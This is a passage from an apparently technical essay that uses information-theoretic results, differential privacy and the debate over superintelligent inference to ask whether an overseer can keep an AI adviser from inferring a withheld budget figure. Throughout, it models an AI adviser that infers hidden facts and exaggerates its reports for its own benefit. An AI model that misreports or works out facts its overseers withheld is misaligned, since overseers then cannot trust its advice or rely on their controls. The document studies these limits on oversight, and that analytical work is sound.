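The theorem has three conditions. First, *w* must be hard to guess. Dwork and Naor measure this by *min-entropy*, which is *m* bits if the most likely value has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and they require at least 3*ℓ* + Υ bits, where Υ is a safety margin. They ask for this much because *w* may be related to the secret, and it must stay unpredictable even to someone who knows *y*. Second, a secret of length *ℓ* must exist in all but a small fraction γ of the possible databases. Third, someone who sees the output without any side information must have at most a small chance μ of producing the secret, since otherwise there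 would be no privacy left to lose. Under these conditions, reading the output raises the chance of producing the secret by at least

1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^(−*ℓ*)),

where ε measures how far *r* is from perfectly random.

Suppose the secret is 20 bits long, enough to pick out one value in a million, and that γ and μ are 0.01 and ε is 0.001. A margin of about 20 bits is then sufficient, so *w* needs a min-entropy of about 80 bits, which makes it as unpredictable as 80 coin tosses. A person with only the side information produces the secret at most about 1.1% of the time, but a person who also has the output produces it at least 99% of the time. A staffing plan with a few dozen names, dates and hours could easily contain 80 unpredictable bits.

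The result still holds if noise is added to the output. Each reader may then see a slightly different version of *w*, but all of these versions must yield the same *r*. Dwork and Naor therefore use a *fuzzy extractor*, which recovers the same random bits from any string close enough to the original. The extractor needs extra public data that might reveal part of the secret, so they compute this data from a simulated run of the publishing method, whose output is safe to release by assumption. The attack takes little computation, provided that someone with the database can find a secret in it efficiently.

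Encryption does achieve something like Dalenius's goal. An eavesdropper can learn nothing from a well-encrypted message because only the intended recipient has the key. As Dwork explains, a key can't solve the problem for a database, because the intended recipient and the eavesdropper are the same person. The overseer has the same difficulty. She wants the AI to understand the staffing plan she gives it, and she cannot make the plan intelligible for one purpose but not for another.

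### What the theorem implies for an AI adviser

The theorem shows that for every useful output, some side information would turn it into a disclosure, but not that any real reader has that information. Dwork and Naor say that they demonstrate only "a single, arguably contrived, adversary", and that their result is no reason to give up on limiting disclosure. The side information in the proof comes from someone who has seen the whole database, knows how the publisher will process it and has used that knowledge to encrypt a secret. An AI's training data contains nothing like that about a budget created after training ended.

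This seriously limits how much the theorem can support the argument against designed ignorance. The second premise is about actual ties, which no theorem about possible side information can establish. The theorem does rule out a general proof of safety. The overseer cannot certify a useful file by examining only the file, because its safety also depends on which adviser receives it.

Harmful side knowledge is also often much less contrived than the example in the proof. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the example of Alice, whom everyone knows to eat a lot of chocolate. An anonymous database shows a correlation between eating chocolate and heart attacks, so its readers learn that Alice may be at risk. This happens without anyone planning it, even if Alice isn't in the database. A model learns general regularities like this one from a large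 body of text, and it can apply them to what it reads in the budget file.

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) restates the impossibility result with another simple kind of side knowledge, in which the reader knows everything about everyone except one person and also knows how the publisher produced the output. Suppose a department publishes a total cost of $4.1 million for ten projects, and the AI knows that nine of them together cost $3.6 million. It can subtract to find that the tenth cost $0.5 million. This works for totals and averages, but not for every useful output. If the tenth project had no effect on what the department published, subtraction would not reveal its cost. Dwork and Naor's construction has to be elaborate because it covers that case too.

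The people who write the documents in the file are another source of side information, because they often know the withheld figure. If a colleague mentions that the project is "about twice the size of the harbour contract", an AI that knows the price of that contract can estimate the figure. The colleague has unintentionally done what the person in the proof does, with the harbour contract's price as the key. The overseer may be right that nobody encrypted her secret for the AI to find, but she would also have to be sure that nobody who knew the secret made an informative comparison.

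The overseer could describe the AI's side knowledge and calculate I(F; X | K) on that basis. The result would be valid for an AI that knew no more than she had assumed. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) makes a similar point about publishing methods that rely on an attacker's uncertainty about how they work. Their protection depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows and can weaken as the attacker learns more. An overseer who replaces the AI with a newer model, or lets it search the web, would have to redo the calculation.

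### No free lunch

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011), in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, reach a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't involve a helpful third party. They ask what a publisher must assume about which combinations of facts are possible and how likely each one is.

In outline, suppose there are *k* possible databases, each with a different answer to some sensitive question, and the output lets a reader identify which one it came from with probability at least 1 − ε. This is a reasonable assumption, because an output that could not separate any such databases would be of little use. Then there is a probability distribution over databases that makes all *k* answers equally likely beforehand, but lets a reader who sees the output give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof uses the distribution in which only those *k* databases can occur, each with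 equal probability, so anyone who identifies the database also knows the answer.

As an example with *k* = 2, suppose a staffing plan lists either 12 or 15 people, and the overseer wants to hide which half of its fifth the budget figure falls in. If the department always assigns 12 people to projects in the lower half and 15 to those in the upper half, the plan reveals which half it is. If the department assigns whoever happens to be free, the plan reveals nothing about the half. The plan is identical in both cases and equally useful for scheduling. Kifer and Machanavajjhala conclude that nobody can promise both privacy and usefulness without assuming something about how the data arise.

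They direct this conclusion partly at popular claims about differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect an output. Some of its supporters had said that it requires no assumptions about the data. But when Bob joins a social network, for instance, his friends may form links with one another as a result. A method that hides only Bob's own record can leave these other traces of his presence visible.

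This theorem bears more directly on a capable AI than Dwork and Naor's does, because it requires an assumption about which the AI may know more than the overseer. She might believe that staffing is unrelated to cost, while the AI might have learned from thousands of similar projects that the two are strongly related. Her proof that the plan is safe would then be mathematically correct but wrong about what the AI can infer.

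An overseer can avoid relying on assumptions about what the AI already knows when she controls how the withheld fact arises. Suppose she picks ten invoices to audit by a random draw after the AI's training has ended, and keeps the result apart from everything the AI sees. Her choice F is then independent of the file X and the AI's side knowledge K taken together. I(F; X, K) is zero whatever K contains, so no amount of reasoning will help the AI guess which invoices she picked. This method doesn't work when the withheld fact is what a project needs, because she can't set that by a random draw.

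## What can still be bounded

An overseer can limit how much an AI learns from a file, though she cannot certify that it learns nothing from a useful one. For some kinds of file, she can calculate the limit without knowing anything about the AI. The limit caps the AI's chance of guessing a secret after reading the file at a multiple of its chance before. If its chance was 1% before and the multiple is 5, its chance afterwards is at most 5%.

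### The capacity factor

Let θ be the state, meaning whatever the input is about, and let *x* be one of the inputs the AI might receive. For each possible input, the overseer finds the state that makes it most likely and notes that probability. The *capacity factor* is the sum of these probabilities over all possible inputs:

C = Σₓ max_θ P(*x* | θ).

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, study the logarithm of this number, which they call maximal leakage.

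The signal that indicates the correct fifth of the range has five possible values. Each is certain to appear in some state, so C = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. If a program instead indicates the correct fifth with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the highest probability of each value in any state is 0.6, so C = 5 × 0.6 = 3. If the signal were noise, indicating each fifth with probability 0.2 in every state, C would be 1 and the AI would learn nothing from it.

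The proof that C limits guessing is short. Let *u* be a possible value of the secret and let û(*x*) be the AI's guess after it reads *x*. Its chance of being right is

Σₓ Σ_θ P(θ) P(*x* | θ) P(û(*x*) | θ).

Replacing each P(*x* | θ) with the largest value it takes in any state can only increase the sum. What remains beside it, Σ_θ P(θ) P(û(*x*) | θ), is the chance that the same guess would have been right with no input at all. That is at most the chance of the AI's best uninformed guess, so

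P(right after reading) ≤ C × max_u P(*u*).

The AI's *prior* (what it believed before it saw the input) appears only in the last term. C depends on how the input is produced and on which states are possible, and the overseer can know both.

The result also holds for other measures of success. A *gain function* assigns a score to each combination of guess and truth, so a near miss can get some credit and one discovery can count for more than another. The same proof works with expected scores in place of probabilities, provided no score is negative. With negative scores, the replacement step could lower the sum. Issa and colleagues show that the limit also holds if the AI gets several guesses, or if it chooses which secret to guess after seeing the input. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, prove the same limit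 for non-negative scores that depend on how much probability the guesser gave to the right answer.

In the budget example, an AI that knows nothing about the figure has a 2% chance of guessing it to within 0.01. After seeing the exact fifth, its chance is at most 10%, and after seeing the noisy one, at most 6%. The AI can reach both limits (ignoring guesses at the edges of a fifth), so the overseer could not justify lower ones.

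### Secrets the overseer never thought of

The secret in the proof can be anything connected with the state, and the overseer does not have to name it or know that it exists. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) uses the term *collateral leakage* for what a program reveals about facts it never handles. In its example, a user has one of three equally likely passwords, A, B or C, and must change it to a different one. An onlooker then learns that one of these letters is not the new password. If the letter is A, the old password was A with probability 1/2 and B or C with probability 1/4 each. If the user still has the old password on another account, the onlooker's chance of guessing it in one try has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, although the program that changed the password has no connection with that account.

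The capacity factor covers this case. Each of the three letters the onlooker might glimpse has a probability of at most 1/2 given the old password, so C = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is the ratio of 1/2 to 1/3. Bordenabe and colleagues prove that the same number limits what anyone can learn about any secret correlated with the starting state. They apply this to an encryption program that leaks information about its key as it runs. For an 8-bit key, the standard version leaks all 8 bits, while a version that varies its steps at random leaks at most 3.51 bits, a capacity factor of about 11. That limit also holds for related keys on other machines.

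The limit holds only if the secret is connected to the input solely through the state, and this condition is easy to violate. In the earlier exclusive-or example, C = 1 if the overseer defines the state as the withheld bit alone. Yet an AI that has the key can still work out the bit, because the key also affects the file and she left it out of the state. If she includes the key, the state determines the file completely, so C = 2 and the limit correctly allows the AI's chance of guessing the bit to rise from 50% to 100%.

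The designer therefore has to count as part of the state everything that shapes the input and that the AI might know about. Issa and colleagues show that if she does, side knowledge cannot raise the factor, even if she doesn't know what that knowledge is. She can leave out noise from her own random number generator. If she adds no noise and the state includes everything else that shapes the input, C is the number of different inputs the AI could have received.

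This is compatible with Dwork and Naor's theorem, because their construction requires an output with many possible values. A five-valued signal cannot reveal a 20-bit secret to any reader, because it raises the chance of guessing the secret from about one in a million to at most five in a million.

### Limits on a single input

The capacity factor, C, is an average over all the inputs the AI might have received, so it can be low even if a rare run is disastrous. Suppose there are 1,000 possible states, and a faulty program writes out the exact state once in a million runs and sends a blank page the rest of the time. C is then 1,000 × 0.000001 + 0.999999, or about 1.001. Before the program runs, the overseer can correctly say that the AI will gain almost nothing on average. But if the fault occurs, the AI learns the exact state. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information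 flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) distinguishes between these two assessments. An average over all runs helps someone decide whether to use a system, whereas a monitor that might stop a run partway has to assess the actual output.

To bound what an AI can infer from any single input, the overseer can divide the input's probability in the state that makes it most likely by its probability in the state that makes it least likely. With the noisy signal, this ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6. By Bayes' rule, no reader's odds on anything connected with the state can then rise more than sixfold, so a belief of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) can rise to at most 40% (6 to 9). With the exact fifths, the ratio is infinite because a state never produces the wrong fifth. An AI that gave the top fifth a 1% chance becomes certain of it on hearing "top fifth", even though C is only 5. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention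 with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem that the largest such ratio is also the largest multiple by which a single input can raise a reader's belief, over all priors that exclude no state.

*Differential privacy* is a limit of this kind for databases. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one record, every output is at most e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, the multiple is about 2.72. If a reader knows all the other records and gives some statement about one person's record a 10% chance of being true, seeing the output can raise the odds from 1:9 to at most 2.72:9, a probability of about 23%.

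The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it may offer little protection when records are related. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats a well-known example in which Bob's medical condition has a value from 1 to *k*, and the number of cancer patients in a database is 10,000 times that value. A procedure with ε = 0.1, stricter than in the calculation above, publishes the number of patients after adding noise with a typical size of 10. Anyone who knows about the relationship can divide the published number by 10,000, round it, and get Bob's value almost without error. The paper proves that when records are correlated, the protection can be arbitrarily close to none.

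A project's cost resembles Bob's condition, because it affects many documents at once. The overseer would therefore need *local differential privacy*, which treats everything she hands over as a single record. For any two possible files, the probabilities of each output must then be within a factor of e^ε of each other. This also keeps the capacity factor at or below e^ε. The converse is false, since the faulty program has a C close to 1 but no finite ε. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) contains the general result that average leakage can approach zero while ε goes to infinity.

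With a limit on every input, the overseer can design her signal to tolerate some inference. Suppose the AI knows which interval of width *w* contains the state and considers every point in it equally likely. It then reads a background file released at some ε. The file raises the AI's estimate the most if it makes every state above some cutoff e^ε times as likely as every state below it. Some algebra shows that the worst cutoff coincides with the new estimate, which lies above the middle of the interval by

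*w* × (√R/(1 + √R) − 1/2), where R = e^ε.

Setting this equal to the margin for honest reporting found earlier, *w*/2 − 0.1, gives the largest ε that each signal can tolerate.

| Signal | Largest tolerable ε | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fifths | 0 | 0.0033 |
| Quarters | 0.81 | 0.0052 |
| Thirds | 1.69 | 0.0093 |
| Halves | 2.77 | 0.0208 |

At ε = 1 she would have to use thirds. Her loss would be 0.0093, slightly less than the 0.0100 from letting the adviser decide. Here the bound is enough to keep the advice honest, but only because the AI started with no opinion about where in the interval the state lay.

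### Prior beliefs and repeated inputs

The limits apply only to the change in the AI's beliefs, which is all the overseer controls. With the noisy signal, an AI that has no idea of the state can name the correct fifth 60% of the time. If an AI could already guess some other secret 30% of the time from its training, the same factor of 3 would allow up to 90%, and if it started at a third or better, there would be no limit. A factor close to 1 is more helpful. Issa and colleagues show that a factor of C can never raise the chance of a correct guess by more than 1 − 1/C, which is about 9 percentage points when C = 1.1. But an AI that was already right 85% of the time could still reach 93.5%.

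The overseer does not have to recalculate C when she replaces the AI with a newer model. However, the newer model may start from a better guess, and its reports depend on its final beliefs.

The limits also weaken as inputs accumulate. Capacity factors for independent inputs multiply, so ten noiseless five-valued inputs about unrelated matters have a combined factor of 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. Values of ε add up in the worst case, so ten releases at ε = 1 can amount to ε = 10, which would allow a belief of 10% to rise to 99.96%.

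Repetition is a problem even if all the inputs concern the same fact. If the program draws fresh noise each time someone asks which fifth the state is in, an AI with no prior opinion can take the most frequent of ten answers and be right about 95% of the time, compared with 60% for a single answer. The program can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it.

Coarse inputs are often easier to bound than noisy ones. If an overseer adds normally distributed noise to a normally distributed quantity, which has no upper or lower limit, the capacity factor is infinite however large the noise is. Rounding the quantity to one of five values gives a factor of 5. Issa and colleagues find a similar difference between ways of hiding the timing of keystrokes sent over a network, which can help an eavesdropper guess a password. Holding each packet for a random time cannot reduce the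 leak below a certain rate. Releasing packets in batches at fixed times can make the leak as small as the designer likes, but smaller leaks require longer delays.

### Ordinary text

So far the inputs have been signals with only a few possible values, but the AI in the budget example also has to read a staffing plan and some correspondence. If it receives a single page of 2,000 characters unchanged, the capacity factor is the number of possible pages. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses an alphabet of 93 letters, digits and symbols, which gives about 2^13,000 possible pages.

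Most of those pages would be gibberish, so a fairer calculation counts only how unpredictable real English is. Scheibner and colleagues measured how well language models predict the next character from the text before it. The uncertainty keeps falling as the preceding text grows to thousands of characters, and they infer that in some kinds of text it must be less than half a bit per character once the general context is known. At half a bit per character, the page contains 1,000 bits. Maximal leakage is never less than the average information in an input, so the factor is at least 2^1,000.

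If a budget figure has 100 equally likely values, a factor of 100 allows the AI to go from a 1% chance of guessing it to certainty, so a factor of 100 or more gives the overseer no limit. This conclusion does not depend on the exact measurement. Even if English were a hundred times more predictable than measured, the page would contain 10 bits and have a factor of about 1,000. But a large capacity factor does not mean that the page reveals the figure, since a page describing the office garden would have one just as large.

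She could get a tighter limit by modelling how the text depends on the withheld figure, but she would again be relying on assumptions that the AI may know more about than she does. She could also have a program rewrite the text with enough randomness to satisfy local differential privacy. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) shows what six such methods did to a two-sentence product review. At ε = 10, one method returned nothing, another returned "I am being used by Asos", and most of the rest produced strings of unrelated words. At ε = 1,000, one method returned the review almost word for word. But ε = 10 already permits a multiple of about 22,000, so there was almost no formal protection left at the level where the text became readable.

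The real leak may be much smaller than ε allows. Li and colleagues therefore test the methods by having an attacker try to pick the original of a rewritten text from a set of candidates. The attacker's success rate varies widely among methods with the same stated ε, partly because some apply ε to each word and others to each sentence. The test is useful for comparing methods, but it cannot replace the limit set by ε, because a more capable reader might succeed where this attacker failed.

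Another option is to rewrite only the sensitive parts of a text. *DP-IPI* (2026) tests this on clinical notes, using a program that finds and replaces only the details that could indirectly identify a patient. At every ε tested, the edited notes were about as useful as the originals and significantly more useful than notes rewritten in full. But the rest of each note is unchanged, so the guarantee does not cover what a capable reader could infer from it.

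Usefulness conflicts with a meaningful bound because of how the capacity factor is defined. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of guessing a project's completion date, and after reading the plan it can state the date correctly. The plan's factor must then be at least 100. If the plan also answers two unrelated questions that were equally hard to guess, its factor must be at least a million. Since the same factor applies to every secret, a factor this large can't rule out that the plan also reveals the budget figure. Replacing the plan with a form doesn't help much, because four fields with five options each have a factor of 625.

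To get around this conflict, Saeidian and colleagues propose letting a publisher disclose facts that someone who knew the population well could have predicted, such as the average of a very large sample, while protecting facts particular to the case, such as the first row of the table. They prove that if leakage is suitably limited, a reader who has not already ruled out any of the possibilities cannot become certain of a sufficiently unpredictable fact. This suits an agency that publishes statistics, but the overseer wants advice about one project, and good advice depends on names, dates and hours particular to that project. Preventing certainty is also not enough for her, since in the fifths example a hint that moved the adviser's estimate by only 0.001 made the adviser exaggerate.

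## How far greater intelligence extends inference

The third premise is that a highly capable AI can work out the withheld fact from what it reads and what it already knows. For this to be true, the file and the AI's existing knowledge must together contain enough information to settle the fact, and the AI must be able to do the reasoning. Greater intelligence helps only with the reasoning. Mutual information doesn't account for limits on reasoning, because it measures what a reader with unlimited ability could learn.

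### Information that a reader cannot extract

Encryption separates the two requirements. Suppose the file includes a 2,000-character page that states the budget figure, but a colleague has encrypted it with a one-time pad, using a random key as long as the page, and the AI doesn't have the key. For every possible page, some key would have produced the same encrypted text. However intelligent the AI was, trying every key would only give it a list of all possible pages, including some for every budget figure, and no reason to prefer one to another.

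Most encryption uses a much shorter key, often 128 bits, which a program stretches into as many random-looking bits as the message needs. There are then only 2^128 keys to try. By the earlier estimates, about 2^1,000 of the 2^13,000 possible pages are plausible English, so the chance that even one wrong key produces a readable page is about 2^128 × 2^1,000 / 2^13,000, which is effectively zero. The encrypted page therefore determines the original, and the mutual information between them is as high as it can be. But a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years to try them all.

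Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that depends on the reader's ability. They start from a set V of prediction methods that the reader can use. Each method takes an input and assigns a probability to every possible value of the fact. Its score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a lower score is better. H_V(F | X) is the best score that any method in V achieves with the input, and H_V(F) is the best score without it. The usable information is the difference:

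I_V(X → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | X).

If V contains every possible method, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be much lower. Suppose the file contains both the encoded bit and the key from the earlier exclusive-or example. A reader that can use only one of them gets no usable information about the withheld bit, while a reader that can compare them gets one bit.

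Processing an input, for example by decrypting a page, can also increase its usable information, although the data processing inequality means that it can't increase mutual information. An overseer who finds that a weak model can't recover the figure from the file has therefore learned little about what a stronger model could do.

She could estimate usable information directly from past projects for which she knew both the file and the figure. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of such an estimate, but keeping that error small requires a lot of data. Suppose she wants to estimate the usable information about a single bit, whether the figure is in the upper or lower half, and considers only methods that never give either half less than a 1% chance. For 98% confidence that the estimate is within about 0.14 bits of the true value, their formula requires at least 78,000 past projects,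 and more if the methods are complex.

### How the difficulty grows

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limit the reader's computing time instead of listing its methods. For a given time limit, they look for the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the bits still needed to specify the data with its help. The program's length, which they call *epiplexity*, measures the structure that a reader with that much time can find, and the remaining bits measure what still looks random to that reader.

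The output of a secure random-number generator provably looks almost entirely random to a reader with realistic computing time, who can learn almost no structure from it. For example, a generator might turn a 128-bit starting value into a million bits. A reader with unlimited computing time would have only 128 bits to find out, while a limited one would face about a million unpredictable bits. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. An AI that discovered a much faster way to reverse such functions might therefore break ordinary encryption, but it could not break a properly used one-time pad.

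An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how the computing power needed to recover hidden information can grow. They took a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and updated it four times by a fixed rule that sets each cell's new value from its own value and its two neighbours' values. They hid the first *h* cells of the starting row and trained language models to predict the final row from the rest. The models reached the best possible score, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with *h*. This fits a strategy of trying all 2^*h* possible starting rows and discarding those that conflict with the part of the final row already seen. For this kind of problem, a thousand times more computing power recovers only about ten more hidden bits.

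Other hidden information is much easier to recover. In a second experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, in which the chance of each symbol depended only on the symbol before it. The model saw only part of the table of probabilities. It learned to estimate the missing ones by counting how often one symbol followed another in the sequence, and its predictions came close to the theoretical optimum. The model had therefore learned a skill that the program generating its data never used.

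Office documents probably resemble the second case more than the first. Each trace of a project's cost shifts a reader's estimate a little, and nobody has designed the traces to make the cost hard to work out. Training a language model to predict text also rewards this kind of inference. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who gives the example of a murder mystery. To predict the culprit's name when the book reveals it, a model must work it out from the clues, even though the writer may have chosen the culprit first and invented the clues afterwards.

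### Starving an AI of information

Several writers on advanced AI have doubted that an overseer could make it harmless by keeping information from it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses "stunting", or limiting what an AI can do. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) summarises this as giving the AI inferior hardware or data. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the book, Bostrom warns that a strong AI may infer a lot even when it seems to have access to very little.

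The philosopher David Chalmers considers a stricter arrangement, in which developers run an AI inside a simulated world and observe it from outside. He argues that they would have to keep information about people from leaking in, as well as keep the AI from getting out. Some information would still leak in, because the AI could draw conclusions from how the developers designed the world. If the AI could read human texts, Chalmers thinks, it could easily model much of human psychology. He calls perfect isolation unattainable for an AI far beyond human intelligence, but still recommends minimising the information that early and less capable systems receive.

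Neither Bostrom nor Chalmers estimates how much an AI could infer from a given amount of data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much more specific claim through a story about a future humanity, with an average IQ of 140, that receives a message in the flickering of stars. The message is a series of pictures, each of about 4.2 million bits, that arrive ten years apart. From the first picture, physicists guess that it shows a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. The second shows movement, and the third shows how the movement changes, which forces them to revise their equations. Later pictures look much as the physicists expect.

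Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He says that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. It might even guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

He accepts that one more bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and that data uncorrelated with a quantity reveals nothing about it. This limit still allows a lot of inference, since twenty well-chosen bits can single out one hypothesis among a million equally likely ones, and a picture contains millions of bits, although many are redundant. His standard of comparison is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that would need infinite computing power. It considers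 every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates all of them on the data.

### The rebuttal

In an April 2023 essay, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. On titotal's reading, the claim means that the AI would give these theories a high probability. Writing down the equations would not be enough, since random typing could also produce them.

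It grants that the AI could work out a great deal from the first few frames, including that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that the apple speeds up as it falls. But once the AI has established that the acceleration is constant, further frames add less and less.

Many theories would explain that acceleration. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. All of these are simpler than Newton's theory, given only what is in the picture. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view. Two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other.

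Two apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to show it. If they each weigh 0.1 kg and are half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives each an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (The essay's figure is about ten times smaller because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass.) In ten seconds each apple would move little more than a nanometre. If the picture is a metre wide and has 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, roughly 400,000 times the distance the apple moves. A gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder than their attraction. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed heavy lead balls and apparatus built for the purpose.

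The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is even harder to observe. Astronomers found it in a drift of Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and in the slight bending of starlight near the sun during an eclipse. The essay ends by revealing that the apple and the grass in its illustrations are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory, so no reader could have deduced from them which theory is true of the real world.

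Some readers replied that a real photograph contains much more than the motion of the apple. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple bend the light. If the camera recorded a detailed spectrum, an AI might learn something about atoms. titotal answered that a webcam records only three numbers for each point, one each for red, green and blue, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from them.

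Others defended the claim by appealing to ideal induction. One reader estimated that the basic laws of physics would fit in a program of less than a kilobyte, while a few images supply megabytes of data, more than enough to single out the laws. Another pointed out that the laws alone don't predict any pixels. A complete hypothesis must also include a camera, a planet of a certain size and a species of tree that bears apples, and this part is much longer than the laws. An ideal reasoner might then prefer more complicated laws if they made the rest simpler. It is also unclear whether any physical machine could come close to ideal induction in a reasonable time.

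Another argument was that general relativity might seem about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind used to curved geometry, so such a mind would consider both. titotal replied that Einstein's theory was a natural step for someone who already knew the results of 19th-century experiments on light and electromagnetism, which the AI in the example has not seen. A model trained only on texts from before 1915 would be a fairer comparison with Einstein.

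The rebuttal is stronger on the specific claim, at least if the claim is that the AI would give general relativity a substantial probability. But both sides agree on the principle that matters to an overseer, which is that an intelligent reader's inferences are limited only by its data and prior beliefs.

The AI in the thought experiment also starts with no knowledge of the world, whereas an AI adviser already knows physics and has read about apples. Suppose it sees an apple fall 4.0 cm between the first and second frames and 5.1 cm between the second and third. It can work out the scale because it knows a typical apple is about 8 cm wide, and it knows that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. The extra 1.1 cm must equal 9.8 × *t*², where *t* is the time between frames, so *t* is about a thirtieth of a second. The AI can therefore work out the camera's frame rate from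 three frames, even if someone has removed it from the file. It can still learn almost nothing about the apple's mass from the motion, since heavy and light apples fall at nearly the same rate.

### Unpredictable facts

Even a reader that knows all the physical laws and has a lot of data cannot infer some facts. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, discuss chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

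Better measurements extend a forecast only slightly. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise add about ten days. Even these gains eventually end, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting conditions, and in some systems these tiny uncertainties quickly grow to a visible size. Heninger and Johnson conclude that no intelligence can predict such a system in detail for long. They think some aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for the same reason, but they consider the question unsettled.

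Chaos can keep an AI from inferring a withheld fact about the future, such as whether a storm will delay building work on a certain day next winter. It does little to keep the AI from inferring a cost estimate that someone has already made and discussed with colleagues. Averages also often remain predictable in chaotic systems. An AI adviser that can't forecast the storm may still know that a third of winter projects run late, and could use that to improve its estimate of the total cost. However, Heninger and Johnson note that in more complicated chaotic systems, the averages can also change unpredictably.

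### Two secrets that people worked out

People have inferred well-protected facts from public sources. In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Colleagues who knew the identity of a secret material in the new hydrogen bomb would not tell him what it was. As Alchian later remembered it, he looked up which companies produced the plausible materials and followed their share prices over the months before a test in early 1954. One company's shares rose from about $2 or $3 to about $13. He named its product in a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", which he circulated within RAND, and two days later he was ordered to withdraw it.

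The order suggested that Alchian was right. In 2014, long after the government had declassified the identity of the material, the economist Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis with historical share prices and confirmed that Alchian had picked the correct one. The government had kept the documents secret, but it did not control the company's share price. That evidence was far from conclusive by itself, since shares can rise for many reasons. But Alchian did not need much information, because general scientific knowledge had already reduced the possibilities to a short list, and choosing one item from a list of eight takes only three bits.

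A later experiment tested a much more complicated inference. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to secret information could design a nuclear weapon. Over the course of the project, the laboratory employed three physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work. They could use only published literature. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the experiment in writing, and specialists at the laboratory told them what the result would have been. After about two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible, though nobody built it.

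The physicists knew from the start that such weapons were possible, and the basic science was public, so secrecy could no longer withhold either. The answers to their proposed experiments also gave them information that was not in the literature, so the case does not show that reading and thinking were enough. This fits titotal's argument that reasoning has to be combined with suitable observations. But any working design would do, so many facts about the existing weapons could stay hidden without stopping the physicists.

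### The limit for a biased adviser

An AI adviser is in a similar position, since it can profit from exaggerating without knowing the exact budget figure. Let X be everything it receives, including its signal, and K its side knowledge. Its remaining uncertainty about the figure can never be lower than that of an ideal reader:

H(F | X, K) ≤ H_V(F | X, K).

The left side is the uncertainty about the figure that remains however intelligent the reader is. It is zero if the input and the side knowledge together determine the figure. The right side is the uncertainty of an AI that can use only the methods in V. Greater intelligence can reduce the right side until it equals the left.

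Suppose the AI can calculate the project's staff costs exactly from the staffing plan and published salaries, but the price of some equipment depends on a sealed bid that left no other trace. No AI could then infer the exact figure, and even an ideal reader could only narrow it to a range 0.04 wide, with every value equally likely. But if the signal narrows the figure to one fifth of the full range, the AI can still tell which fifth of that fifth contains it. As before, the AI exaggerates when its estimate is above the middle, which raises the overseer's expected loss from 0.0033 to about 0.0085.

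Suppose the signal is an interval of width *w*, and the AI adviser can narrow the figure down to a range of width *r* inside it. If that range is at the top of the interval, the adviser's estimate is *w*/2 − *r*/2 above the middle. Honest reporting still requires the estimate to be at most *w*/2 − 0.1 above the middle, so *r* must be at least 0.2, or twice the bias, for any *w*. A coarser signal therefore does not help by itself if the adviser can use other sources to narrow the figure down to a range smaller than 0.2.

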